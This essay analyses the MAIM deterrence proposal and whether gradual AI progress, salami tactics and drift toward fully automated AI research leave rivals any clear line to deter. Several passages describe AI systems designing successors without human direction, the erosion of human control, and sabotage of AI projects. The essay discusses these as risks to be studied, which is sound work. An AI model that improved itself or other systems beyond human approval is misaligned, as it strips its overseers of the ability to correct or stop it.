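# Whether gradual AI progress leaves any superintelligence bid for rivals to deter

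## The proposal to allow economic AI and deter superintelligence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between states that compete in artificial intelligence. States would keep selling AI, using it in their armed forces and improving it, but each would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that threatened the rivals' survival. The main target is a superintelligence bid, an attempt by one state to build AI strong enough to dominate the others. Such AI would most likely be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposal works only if states can tell such a bid from ordinary AI development. Critics doubt that they can, because the same general models serve both purposes and each new model is only somewhat better than the last.

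Suppose a company releases a model that programs better than any before it. Customers pay for it, and the company's own researchers use it to write training code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. This could be commerce or a step in a superintelligence bid. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is already close to being this company. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has 11,900 customers above $100,000, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reports from the same filing that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code and that Anthropic became profitable in record time. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's estimate that Claude "leads"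 that share of its AI research and development.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build better AI. He also finds a warning in it that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. If he is right, a foreign government could not object to Anthropic's bid for superintelligence without also objecting to its business, because the company has one plan for both.

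### What the strategy proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Their strategy has three parts, which the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes.

Deterrence, which includes MAIM, concerns rival states. Nonproliferation concerns terrorists and other non-state groups. States would track advanced AI chips, stop smugglers, and guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as they guard classified intelligence, while developers would build protections against misuse into the models. Competitiveness covers whatever makes a state stronger through AI: using it in weapons, intelligence work and military command, making chips at home in case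 Taiwan is invaded, writing laws for AI agents, and easing the political disruption caused by automation. Deterrence is the new idea, while the other two are conventional policy, as Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

The case for the proposal starts from the claim that a state that builds superintelligence endangers others whether or not it keeps control of it. If it keeps control, it has the equivalent of a large staff of superhuman scientists and engineers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such a state to develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, possibly including some that would undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of restraint would not help much. In their example, American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including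 its allies.

A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it thinks engineers can control a superintelligence. But it must believe that the project may succeed, and to fear domination, it must also believe that the project may succeed with a substantial lead. A week would not be enough. The gap in capabilities between the two sides is what matters, as Delaney stresses in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and no threshold gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a few days early.

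Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the whole argument as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the state that threatens sabotage ("ASI" in the essay's title stands for artificial superintelligence). China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. Given that expectation, China acts, and delays American development by at least six months. Given both, the United States backs down sooner than risk a world war. Delaney puts the first premise at about 70 percent and each of the others at about 60, which gives

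0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or roughly one chance in four that MAIM slows American AI in this way. These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney adds that the premises influence one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the Americans to escalate. Still, the arithmetic is worth having in view. Someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still expect the conclusion to fail.

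That estimate concerns the prediction that states will behave like this. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states do so deliberately, because they think states will drift into threats of sabotage anyway and a planned version would be safer than an improvised one. Under their proposal, states would build datacenters away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to widen into a general war. States would also discuss what they will not tolerate and agree on an escalation ladder, which orders responses from small, covert and narrow to large, open and destructive. A worried state would start at the bottom, and the other side would have a chance to stop at each rung. Hendrycks and Khoja add that where talks have failed, a state can also use a mild response from the lower rungs to show the other side that it has gone too far.

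### Where the proposal needs a line

In the part of their recommendation headed "Distinguish Between Destabilizing AI Projects and Acceptable Use", Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and that with inspectors it need not rely on spies alone to decide whether sabotage is justified. The state could then spare datacenters that only run consumer services.

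The rest of the strategy also depends on the distinction between economic AI and superintelligence. Under the competitiveness part, each state should get as much economic and military strength from AI as it can, in the hope that rivals will work on chips, drones and resilience instead of superintelligence. If states sabotaged every advance, they would have nothing left to compete in, so they must let some advances pass and need a way to decide which.

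The proposal mostly uses examples to distinguish the AI it would deter from the AI it would allow. Its leading example is an "intelligence recursion", the full automation of AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people directing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with today's AI-assisted research, which people still direct. An appendix lists fully autonomous AI research as a critical capability, along with expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja rule out one popular candidate, artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they agree that the term is too empty to shape what a rival expects.

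The company with the good programming model fits neither category comfortably. Its people still direct the research, so this is not a recursion, but the model it sells is also what would make one possible. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis argues that a developer who sets out only to build the best programming model will probably gain new ability in AI research as well. A government that learned exactly what the company wanted from its model would therefore still not know how far the model had brought it towards full automation.

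### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an act by attaching a penalty to it. The same essay defines a red line as a stated limit whose crossing triggers a response, and a threat as the commitment to respond. The threat is credible if the other side believes that the deterring state has the means to respond and would use them despite what it would lose by doing so. The penalty must also outweigh what the other side hopes to gain.

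The essay uses the example of Taiwan, where the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm. Under a policy known as strategic ambiguity, Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight. The uncertainty is therefore about the American response, since an invasion would be easy to recognise.

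A state can deter a rival in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invader could not win. Deterrence by punishment leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds, as with economic sanctions. Sabotaging an AI project is denial because it targets the project itself. Attacking targets unrelated to AI, at the top of the escalation ladder, is punishment, which MIRI regards as more dangerous because it invites further escalation.

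Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have argued that denial gives a state little reason not to try for superintelligence. If the worst that can happen is that a rival wrecks its project, the state loses about as much by giving the project up in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that does try. Such a state has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which takes resources from the research, and it has a reason to prefer methods that alarm its rivals less. If it ignores every warning, its rivals at least learn what they are dealing with. This is a fair reply, but it means the threat would slow and expose the bid rather than prevent it. It also assumes that rivals know which methods should alarm them.

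Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that the familiar nuclear comparison misleads. Mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other after being attacked, relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, with a state acting before the dangerous AI exists. They use this difference to answer objections about whether retaliation would be reliable, and it does answer them, but it also makes the red line matter more. A state that plans to retaliate can wait for a nuclear strike, which is a discrete event, while one that plans to preempt has to judge an unfinished project inside another country while there is still time to stop it.

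### Three separate claims about the line

Critics tend to raise together several doubts about the line between economic AI and superintelligence. Within a few paragraphs, Mowshowitz says that superintelligence has a murkier definition and threshold than a nuclear bomb, and asks whether rivals could reliably identify an attempt to build it and whether they would be willing to act if they did. These doubts may all be sound, but they concern different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

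The claim that no sharp boundary exists is about AI development itself. If models take over research one task at a time, there may be no day on which assisted research becomes automated research, even to an observer who could read every file in the company. States could still agree on a limit, just as traffic law sets a speed limit although nothing special happens to a car at that speed. But the limit will look arbitrary, and a state that wants to exceed it slightly will always have an argument for doing so.

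The claim that nobody outside could observe the boundary concerns what foreign governments can know, and it could be true even if the boundary were perfectly sharp. A company might take its last researcher out of the loop on a particular day and tell no one. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, writing that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and offering its own figures as a partial remedy. Delaney is more hopeful about spies, and doubts that American companies are secure enough to keep China from following their technical work. But following the work is easier than foreseeing where it leads, and China could fail to foresee that even with an accurate picture of an American project.

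Another claim is that no government would act. A government can see everything a rival is doing and still lack the will to stop it. It may fear a war more than it fears the project, expect to catch up by copying, or not believe in superintelligence. Mowshowitz gives the example of North Korea, which went ahead with nuclear weapons on the correct bet that no one would escalate far enough to stop it, even though few thresholds are clearer than a nuclear test.

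No rule fixes what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Delaney thinks Russia would be bolder if it could count on going unpunished. This is a closer parallel to AI than the Taiwan case because the line itself is vague. It shows that the lack of a sharp boundary does not by itself rule out deterrence. To conclude that deterrence is impossible, one must also assume that rivals will not act on a blurred boundary, which is a claim about governments that facts about AI research alone cannot establish.

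These problems also have different remedies. Inspection makes AI progress easier to observe, but it does little when progress is gradual and has no boundary to find. Agreeing on a numerical threshold would help with that. Neither remedy does much if a government knows the facts and the rule but prefers to wait.

One position is that small steps leave nothing to deter, because no single advance looks worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that fully automating AI research is a distinct stage, different enough from AI-assisted research to justify sabotage. MIRI wants to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, where outsiders have something physical to monitor. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large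 enough to impose its will on all others, given that the two are probably only months apart in AI.

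## The view that small steps leave nothing to deter

If no single advance looks worth a confrontation, a rival may never get a good moment to act. It will have let each advance pass by the time their combined effect is alarming.

David Abecassis sets out the premises of this argument in his essay for MIRI. He uses them to argue for drawing the line earlier, but a more pessimistic reader could accept them and conclude that no line in AI development is worth drawing.

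### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis takes a checklist from the general theory of deterrence, drawing in particular on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. A state can deter another if:

1. the other state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the line;
3. it can communicate the line clearly;
4. the other side believes that it is able to carry out its threat;
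5. the other side believes that it is willing to;
6. the penalty outweighs what the other side would gain;
7. the other side responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

The first condition rules out lines that a rival can get around. China cannot conquer Taiwan without attacking it, so it cannot get around a line drawn at the start of an attack. A company might be able to get around a line drawn at fully automated AI research. If it could reach superintelligence while a few people still signed off on experiments they no longer understood, it would get there without crossing the line. Monitoring also has to be accurate. A state that misses a crossing faces the AI it feared, and one that wrongly concludes that a line was crossed may attack a datacenter that was only serving customers. Finally, the other side has to know what to avoid, or the threat cannot deter it.

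Abecassis thinks AI does badly on all of this, partly because models improve broadly. If a model built for programming also gains research ability, a line meant to cover that ability would have to be about as broad as the models' abilities in general. It would also cover much of the commercial AI that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave alone.

Gains are also hard to predict. For instance, developers have not been able to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Telling developers where the line is does little good if they do not know whether their next training run will cross it. A model's abilities also keep growing after its main training, through further training and through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work on a task over many steps. A test in March may therefore be a poor guide to what the model can do in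 September. Abecassis also expects the speedup that models give researchers to rise smoothly. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development would be one point on such a curve, with no particular threshold at 27 percent.

These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. If nobody can predict what the next model will do, some models will be surprises, and a rival could react to a big enough surprise. The reasons can still all be true, because the overall speedup could rise smoothly while particular abilities arrive suddenly. But the argument works only if the steps are small in whatever frightens rivals, and a sudden jump in hacking ability might frighten them more than another few percent on the speed of research.

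### Salami tactics and boiling-frog drift

Salami tactics means deliberately reaching a forbidden goal by steps too small to provoke a response. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described how he had beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the strategist Thomas Schelling illustrates the method with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. If his parents allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about and goes a little deeper, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

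Schelling's explanation is that most commitments are vague in detail. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every country tolerates some trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. An intruder finds out by probing. It can call the incident an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise it has a precedent for going further. Where the offence has no sharp divisions, the intruder can advance "by imperceptible degrees", and no single act calls for the response the victim promised.

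Letting a step pass sets a precedent that weakens later threats. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then fighting for Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain that the Americans had in effect told them they could have Texas too. A government that kept quiet when AI wrote half of a rival's research code would face a similar complaint if it threatened sabotage when the share reached nine-tenths.

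Maass finds that salami tactics appeal more to governments when retaliation would be damaging, the other side is unlikely to reverse what they have done, and they can easily present it with an accomplished fact and calm its fears about what they will take next. AI development fits this description rather well. Sabotage could start a war, and a rival cannot make researchers forget a method that works. A company can finish a model before announcing it, and can always offer customer demand as an innocent explanation.

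Salami tactics require someone who is pursuing the end goal through small steps. A company that only wants next quarter's customers, under a government with no view about superintelligence, can still end up building it. This is boiling-frog drift, after the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it is too late to jump out. Nobody plans the steps as a route to superintelligence or treats any of them as decisive. Abecassis writes of "salami slicing" by an aggressor, but much of what he describes is drift, such as a model gaining research ability by accident. Real cases may be a mix of the two. If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing correctly, the company intends to automate AI research, while the government that foreign rivals would hold responsible may not have decided anything.

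A government that deliberately advances in small steps watches its rivals and slows down when they look ready to respond, so threats have some effect on it even if they do not stop it. A company that drifts towards superintelligence watches its customers and competitors instead. Spies will find no secret plan to dominate the world, and a rival government that waits for proof of hostile intent may never get it. But drift should be easier to interrupt, because a government with no plan has nothing to abandon and must decide whether to continue once a rival complains. The complaint might be enough to stop the drift, or it might lead the government to adopt the same course as policy. Abecassis gives a reason to fear the second outcome, arguing that a government may let private firms press on towards superintelligence because it worries that interfering would spoil its own chance of winning.

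Hendrycks and colleagues describe drift themselves, in a passage on the "erosion of control". AI systems start by writing emails and end up running departments and supply chains, because firms that refuse to rely on them fall behind, and armies adopt them for the same reason. People lose control "through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, until they cannot switch the systems off without risking collapse. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues add that AGI has "no clear finish line", since an AI might master calculus before it can drive a car. They therefore prefer thresholds for particular abilities.

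Yet when they match threats to remedies, they put the erosion of control under competitiveness, and the remedies there are better forecasts and a duty for AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for. They reserve deterrence for destabilizing superweapons and for the loss of control over an intelligence recursion. This is fairly reasonable, because a country that slowly hands its economy over to AI mostly endangers itself, and sabotage from abroad is an odd remedy for that.

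They do not explain why AI research should escape the erosion they expect elsewhere. A laboratory also faces competitive pressure, and its managers can hand over decisions one at a time because each handover saves a little time. If the recursion begins this way, it is an example of erosion too, and a series of small, sensible decisions leads to what rivals are supposed to stop by force.

### What an attack is worth

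Whether small steps protect a project depends on how a rival calculates its losses. In an example with invented numbers, the rival expects to lose 100 units if a superintelligence bid succeeds and 15 if it attacks the project, counting the risk of war. If the bid would succeed in one step, the rival attacks, since 15 is much less than 100.

If the developer divides the same bid into ten steps, the rival loses 10 at each step. A rival that judges each step alone compares that 10 with the 15 it would lose by acting, and does nothing. It does the same at every later step, and after ten decisions that each looked correct, it has lost 100 to avoid losing 15. The developer has hidden nothing, and the result is the same as if it had completed the bid in one step.

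Abecassis asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. One reason may be that rivals judge each step alone. But rivals would also hold back if they expected to catch up or did not believe in superintelligence, so their inaction is weak evidence that small steps protect AI projects.

A rival that looks ahead considers what will follow if it lets a step pass. Before the first step it has 100 to lose, so it attacks at once, provided that a single attack would end the project for good. Waiting would be foolish, but even after eight steps the rival would still have 20 left to lose and should attack. Only after nine steps would it have less left to lose, 10, than the 15 it would lose by attacking. The threat is credible because the developer can see that the rival would do better by carrying it out. If the developer works this out in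 advance, it may never start, and the rival would avoid the loss of 15.

Much depends on whether an attack would end the project for good, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do that. Developers track training closely and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. AI chips are spread across many places and may differ in design and ownership. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits that this is a limited sample. Players in an exercise are also a poor guide to what real attacks would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while,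 but that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training would eventually let developers pass the old frontier without big datacenters.

Suppose, then, that an attack holds off only one step, and that the rival must attack again to hold off the next. Looking ahead no longer gives the rival a reason to attack. It loses 15 with each attack and avoids a loss of 10, so holding off all ten steps would mean losing 150 to save 100. With these numbers, an attack must hold off at least two steps to be worth making. A delay is worth more if the rival uses the time to catch up, because it fears the gap between the two sides. Still, a rival can foresee every step and find no attack worth making at any point.

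### Rivals that look ahead

Political scientists have studied the same problem with territory and arms. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, gives the standard account. A rising state wants to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state wants to believe it, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now.

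Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which it will. Because war is destructive, peace leaves a surplus, which is whatever remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. War follows if the shift in power before the declining state's next chance to act is larger than this surplus. In the simplest case, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up once, by Δ, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what the two sides are fighting over. If they care enough about the future, they fight when

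Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 15 percent, the rise must exceed 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percentage points, to bring on a war. A single rise of 60 points would therefore do so, but none of ten successive 6-point rises would. This is a more rigorous form of the small-steps argument.

However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary for war. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analyses shifts over any number of periods and finds war in a broader set of cases. Slow but persistent shifts can cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. A rival that foresees enough small steps may fight even if no single step would justify war.

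James Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, reached a result much more favorable to a state that expands in small steps. Two states share a territory. In each period one of them proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Holding more land improves a state's chance of winning, so every concession weakens the side that makes it. Both sides know all of this and can look as far ahead as they like. They still never fight, provided that neither is risk-seeking, that the military odds change continuously with territory, and that the state making the demands can make them as small as it wants. It keeps each demand just small enough that the other side prefers accepting it to fighting.

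The victim gives way because it will have another chance to fight in the next period, and anyone who discounts the future gains something by putting a war off. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each slice is

*c*(1 − δ)²,

where *c* is the victim's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Fearon measures the cost in units in which holding all the land for one period is worth 1. To carry the illustration over, let δ be 0.9. Holding everything forever is then worth 10, so a war that costs 15 percent of the total has *c* = 1.5, and the slice comes to 0.015, or 1.5 percent of the land. In this model the rival would fight over steps of 10 but put up with steps of 1.5, and a slicer that started with almost nothing would have everything after about 67 of them. If the land had no military value, the same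 victim would give up 15 percent at once and then nothing more.

So looking ahead makes the slices thinner but doesn't end them. Thinner slices also help the developer only if progress slows. If releases come twice as often and each is half the size, a rival that looks ahead has twice as many chances to act and loses just as much in a year. A developer racing its competitors may be unable to slow down to suit a foreign government.

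AI development differs from Fearon's game in another way that favours deterrence. In the game, the state making demands keeps each one small enough for the other state to tolerate. When AI capabilities drift upward gradually, nobody limits the steps this way, so a company that releases the best model it can may give its country a bigger gain than the rival will tolerate.

Peace in the model also fails when a small gain brings a jump in the chance of winning, as when an army gets across a river. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can be enough if the victim is patient. Powell traces this to how the model treats losses from war, which makes them almost negligible for very patient states. If war instead destroys a lasting share *d* of what is at stake, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is again about 18 percentage points when *d* is 15 percent. For deterrence, then, whether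 the automation of AI research contains a large jump in power matters more than whether it has a sharp boundary.

Fearon finds that where extra land adds little to a state's chance of winning a war, slicing leads to a rough balance of power rather than conquest. If the same were true of AI, the rival would never stand to lose the whole 100.

But secrecy may make deterrence harder. Fearon and Powell assume that each side can see what the other is doing. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* relaxes that assumption and concludes that it may be impossible to deter a state from claiming too much if the other side's information about the claim is private. A government that learns about a foreign model from a spy is in roughly this position, because the developer does not know what the government has found out.

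### Clear cases on either side of a vague boundary

The argument also has a logical gap, since a boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle, starts with a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so it seems that one could remove all but one grain and still have a heap. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but very few of them conclude that a single grain is a heap.

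AI research has clear cases too. A laboratory whose staff use a model to correct their code is doing AI-assisted research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at perhaps 100 times the pace of a human. If those copies design the next model with nobody directing them, the research is fully automated. Officials could argue for years about the cases in between. A rival could tolerate all of those cases and still threaten to sabotage fully automated research, so gradual progress alone does not rule out deterrence.

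Schelling did not think that salami tactics always work. The Soviets tried them for a long time in Cuba, he writes, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. Vagueness can also make the intruder nervous. If a country is known to react sometimes when it need not, loopholes become less inviting, and an occasional booby trap can partly substitute for a reliable trip-wire. This advice would be awkward for MAIM, though, because Schelling also insists that a threat must come with an assurance that the other side will be safe if it stops. If rivals occasionally sabotaged projects in the doubtful zone, developers of ordinary commercial AI would lose that assurance, and with it much of their reason to hold back.

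The best reply to the point about clear cases is that they may come too late. Abecassis objects that a rival that waits for fully automated research has waited about as long as it could. He sees only a short distance between acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, and something like a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Suppose sabotage takes six months to organise. If the first undisputed case of full automation comes three months before a decisive advantage, a rival that waited for it can't act in time. If it comes two years before, the rival can ignore every doubtful case and still act in time.

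## The view that full automation of AI research is a distinct stage

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the first undisputed case of full automation to come early enough that a rival could tolerate AI-assisted research for years and still have months to stop a fully automated project before it produces superintelligence. The small steps before full automation would then matter little for deterrence, because most of the danger comes after them.

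Suppose, using the invented numbers from the ten-step example, that the rival loses 40 units to AI-assisted research, in steps of 10, and the remaining 60 all at once to full automation. A rival that judges each step alone tolerates the first four. It attacks at the fifth, because 60 is far more than the 15 it would lose by attacking. The developer could avoid the attack only by dividing the last 60 into small steps as well. The view therefore holds only if full automation brings a large gain in power and rivals can treat its start as a single act.

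### From one AI researcher to a million

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines an "intelligence recursion" as "fully autonomous AI research and development", a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja repeat. Each generation of AI designs the next with very little human oversight. The term applies even if progress levels off after a few rounds. If progress doesn't level off, and the rounds are quick, the recursion becomes what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

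The strategy's imagined fleet has 10,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times the pace of a human:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000.

The owner of a system that fully automates AI research has the equivalent of a million researchers working around the clock. In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagines up to 100,000 copies and compares them with the roughly 200 researchers he supposes OpenAI to have. Even 100,000 copies would provide 500 times as much research labor as that staff.

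Progress would speed up by less than 5,000 times, since experiments use up computing power and a long training run stays long however many researchers are waiting for it. Hendrycks and colleagues assume an overall speedup of only tenfold, which allows for 99.8 percent of the extra labor going to waste and would still fit a decade of AI development into one year. Forecasters disagree about the true speedup, but the argument does not require an intelligence explosion.

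Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when it starts a tenfold recursion, and China carries on at the old pace. Half a year later the United States has made five years of progress and China has made half a year's. The gap, in years of progress at the old pace, is

0.5 + 5 − 0.5 = 5.

A six-month lead has become a five-year lead, provided that China can't steal the new models or start its own recursive self-improvement.

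### The steps from a recursion to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja first claim that a recursion is the most plausible route to a decisive advantage. The calculation above is the core of their answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that either country could pull far ahead when the two are only months apart. The present gap is a poor guide to the gap after one side has automated its research. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite developers' expectations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead in AI could turn into a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A government that dismissed these statements as salesmanship would be taking a large risk.

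Hendrycks does not think every dangerous ability should provoke sabotage. In the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, he says that an AI with expert skill in virology would mainly help terrorists, so the great powers share an interest in keeping it out of terrorists' hands. He worries more about AI that could find nuclear submarines at sea or help design a missile defense that could block an enemy's retaliation. Because a superintelligence might deliver several such breakthroughs, he singles out the process most likely to create superintelligence.

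But the most plausible route need not be the only one, and a country might find the submarines with AI that people still direct. Hendrycks himself says in the same conversation that states would not let each other have an intelligence explosion "or some really rapid AI research and development" that led to superintelligence. If very rapid research is enough to justify sabotage, then rivals fear the speed, and full automation is a sign of the danger. A rival that watched only for full automation could miss a project in which a few hundred people directed enormously productive machines.

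Running thousands of automated researchers takes chips, electricity and cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters that give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Hendrycks adds in the podcast that satellites would reveal a giant datacenter in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. These are good reasons to think that nobody could build a secret Manhattan Project for AI, but weaker reasons to think that a rival would notice a recursion. A company could run the automated researchers on machines it had bought to serve customers, and satellite photographs would show no change. In that case Hendrycks relies on spies, who he thinks could monitor an American laboratory by exploiting one unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program its staff use.

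Deterrence also requires the process to last long enough for a rival to interrupt it. Hendrycks describes a state that starts a process and might have superintelligence "a year later". In a post on X that MIRI quotes, he says that a recursion by thousands of AIs would probably take months and that rivals could discern and disrupt it. A fleet of AI researchers is in one respect easier to disrupt than a training run. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, but the fleet can do no work while its datacenter has no power. The rival would have to keep the power off, though, or cut it repeatedly.

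People who have no stake in MAIM also treat full automation as a distinct stage. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line in 2024 against AI improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, although what counts as meaningful approval remains unclear. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In a statement that Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces, the developers worry that progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

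Simon Lermen, who studies the dangers of automated AI research, gives three reasons for treating it differently from research by people: oversight breaks down when there is too much work to check, each gain in ability helps produce the next, and the speedup will favor making AI more capable over making it safe. All three problems get worse as automation proceeds, so they don't show that full automation is a distinct stage. They do give rivals and allies a shared reason to object well before an American or Chinese victory is in sight. Either side can more easily object to the other crossing a line if many of the other side's own engineers have asked for that line.

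### How exact a line has to be

Critics said that MAIM could not work because it had no red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it does have one, since sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits announced in advance, because a state can shape what its rival thinks it risks in other ways. It can stay deliberately ambiguous, as the United States does about which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, or keep talking to its rival as the technology changes.

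Hendrycks and Khoja's best comparison is with law, where legislators often choose vague words on purpose. For example, people must take "reasonable" care, and this requirement restrains them even though no statute defines it exactly. Tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such words, and they consider it especially fragile. Presumably they mean that people can see from a precise rule how to get around it. A rule that permitted research with one human supervisor would have the same defect, because every laboratory would keep one supervisor to comply with it.

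Courts, however, make a vague standard like "reasonable care" workable. A judge decides after an accident whether the driver met it, and later drivers learn from the decision. Two rival states have no judge, and a state that means to act before superintelligence exists can't wait for harm to occur. Each government would decide for itself which AI projects were unreasonable, and the other would learn of the decision through an attack or the threat of one.

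Talks could help clarify which developments cross a line, much as courts clarify laws. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with an ambiguous line and explain in regular discussions how they would respond to particular developments. IFP similarly recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. In such a meeting, a Chinese official could say that China would tolerate models choosing their own experiments but not training their successors unsupervised. This would be useful even if neither category had a precise boundary.

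If talks fail, a mild attack is meant to convey the message instead, but the strategy also favors attacks that leave few traces. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for a software fault and learn nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can tell who was responsible. That is true of the risk in general, but an attack meant as a message works only if the victim recognizes it as one. The attacker could privately admit responsibility, but that would give the victim someone to retaliate against.

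### Whether the line comes too late

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks. His essay for MIRI is more careful. It notes that others find it plausible that a recursion would outrun any response, then argues that the line is too late "either way" because it leaves so little margin. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are right about something nobody has yet done, the reply answers the worry about days or weeks, but it answers the worry about margin only if a rival can detect the recursion, decide to attack and carry out the attack in that time.

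If a recursion takes a year, which is Hendrycks's figure, a rival that needs three months to be sure it is under way, two to decide and six to organise the sabotage would act in the eleventh month. If the rival had prepared the attack beforehand, it could act in the fifth. Hendrycks and Khoja give a good reason to expect the second case. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would look for weak points before a recursion began. If the recursion took only three weeks, preparation would help only if leaders had also decided in advance, which would mean leaving a cyber command with a frightening standing order to attack another power's datacenters.

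Rivals may not have even five months for sabotage. By then a tenfold recursion will have made about four years of progress, some of it in the skills that protect a datacenter. Mowshowitz expects sabotage by people to work less well as AIs take over more of the work and error checking. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, relies on bribed or threatened insiders to tamper with models and data, and a fully automated laboratory has few insiders. The time left for sabotage is therefore shorter than the time left before superintelligence.

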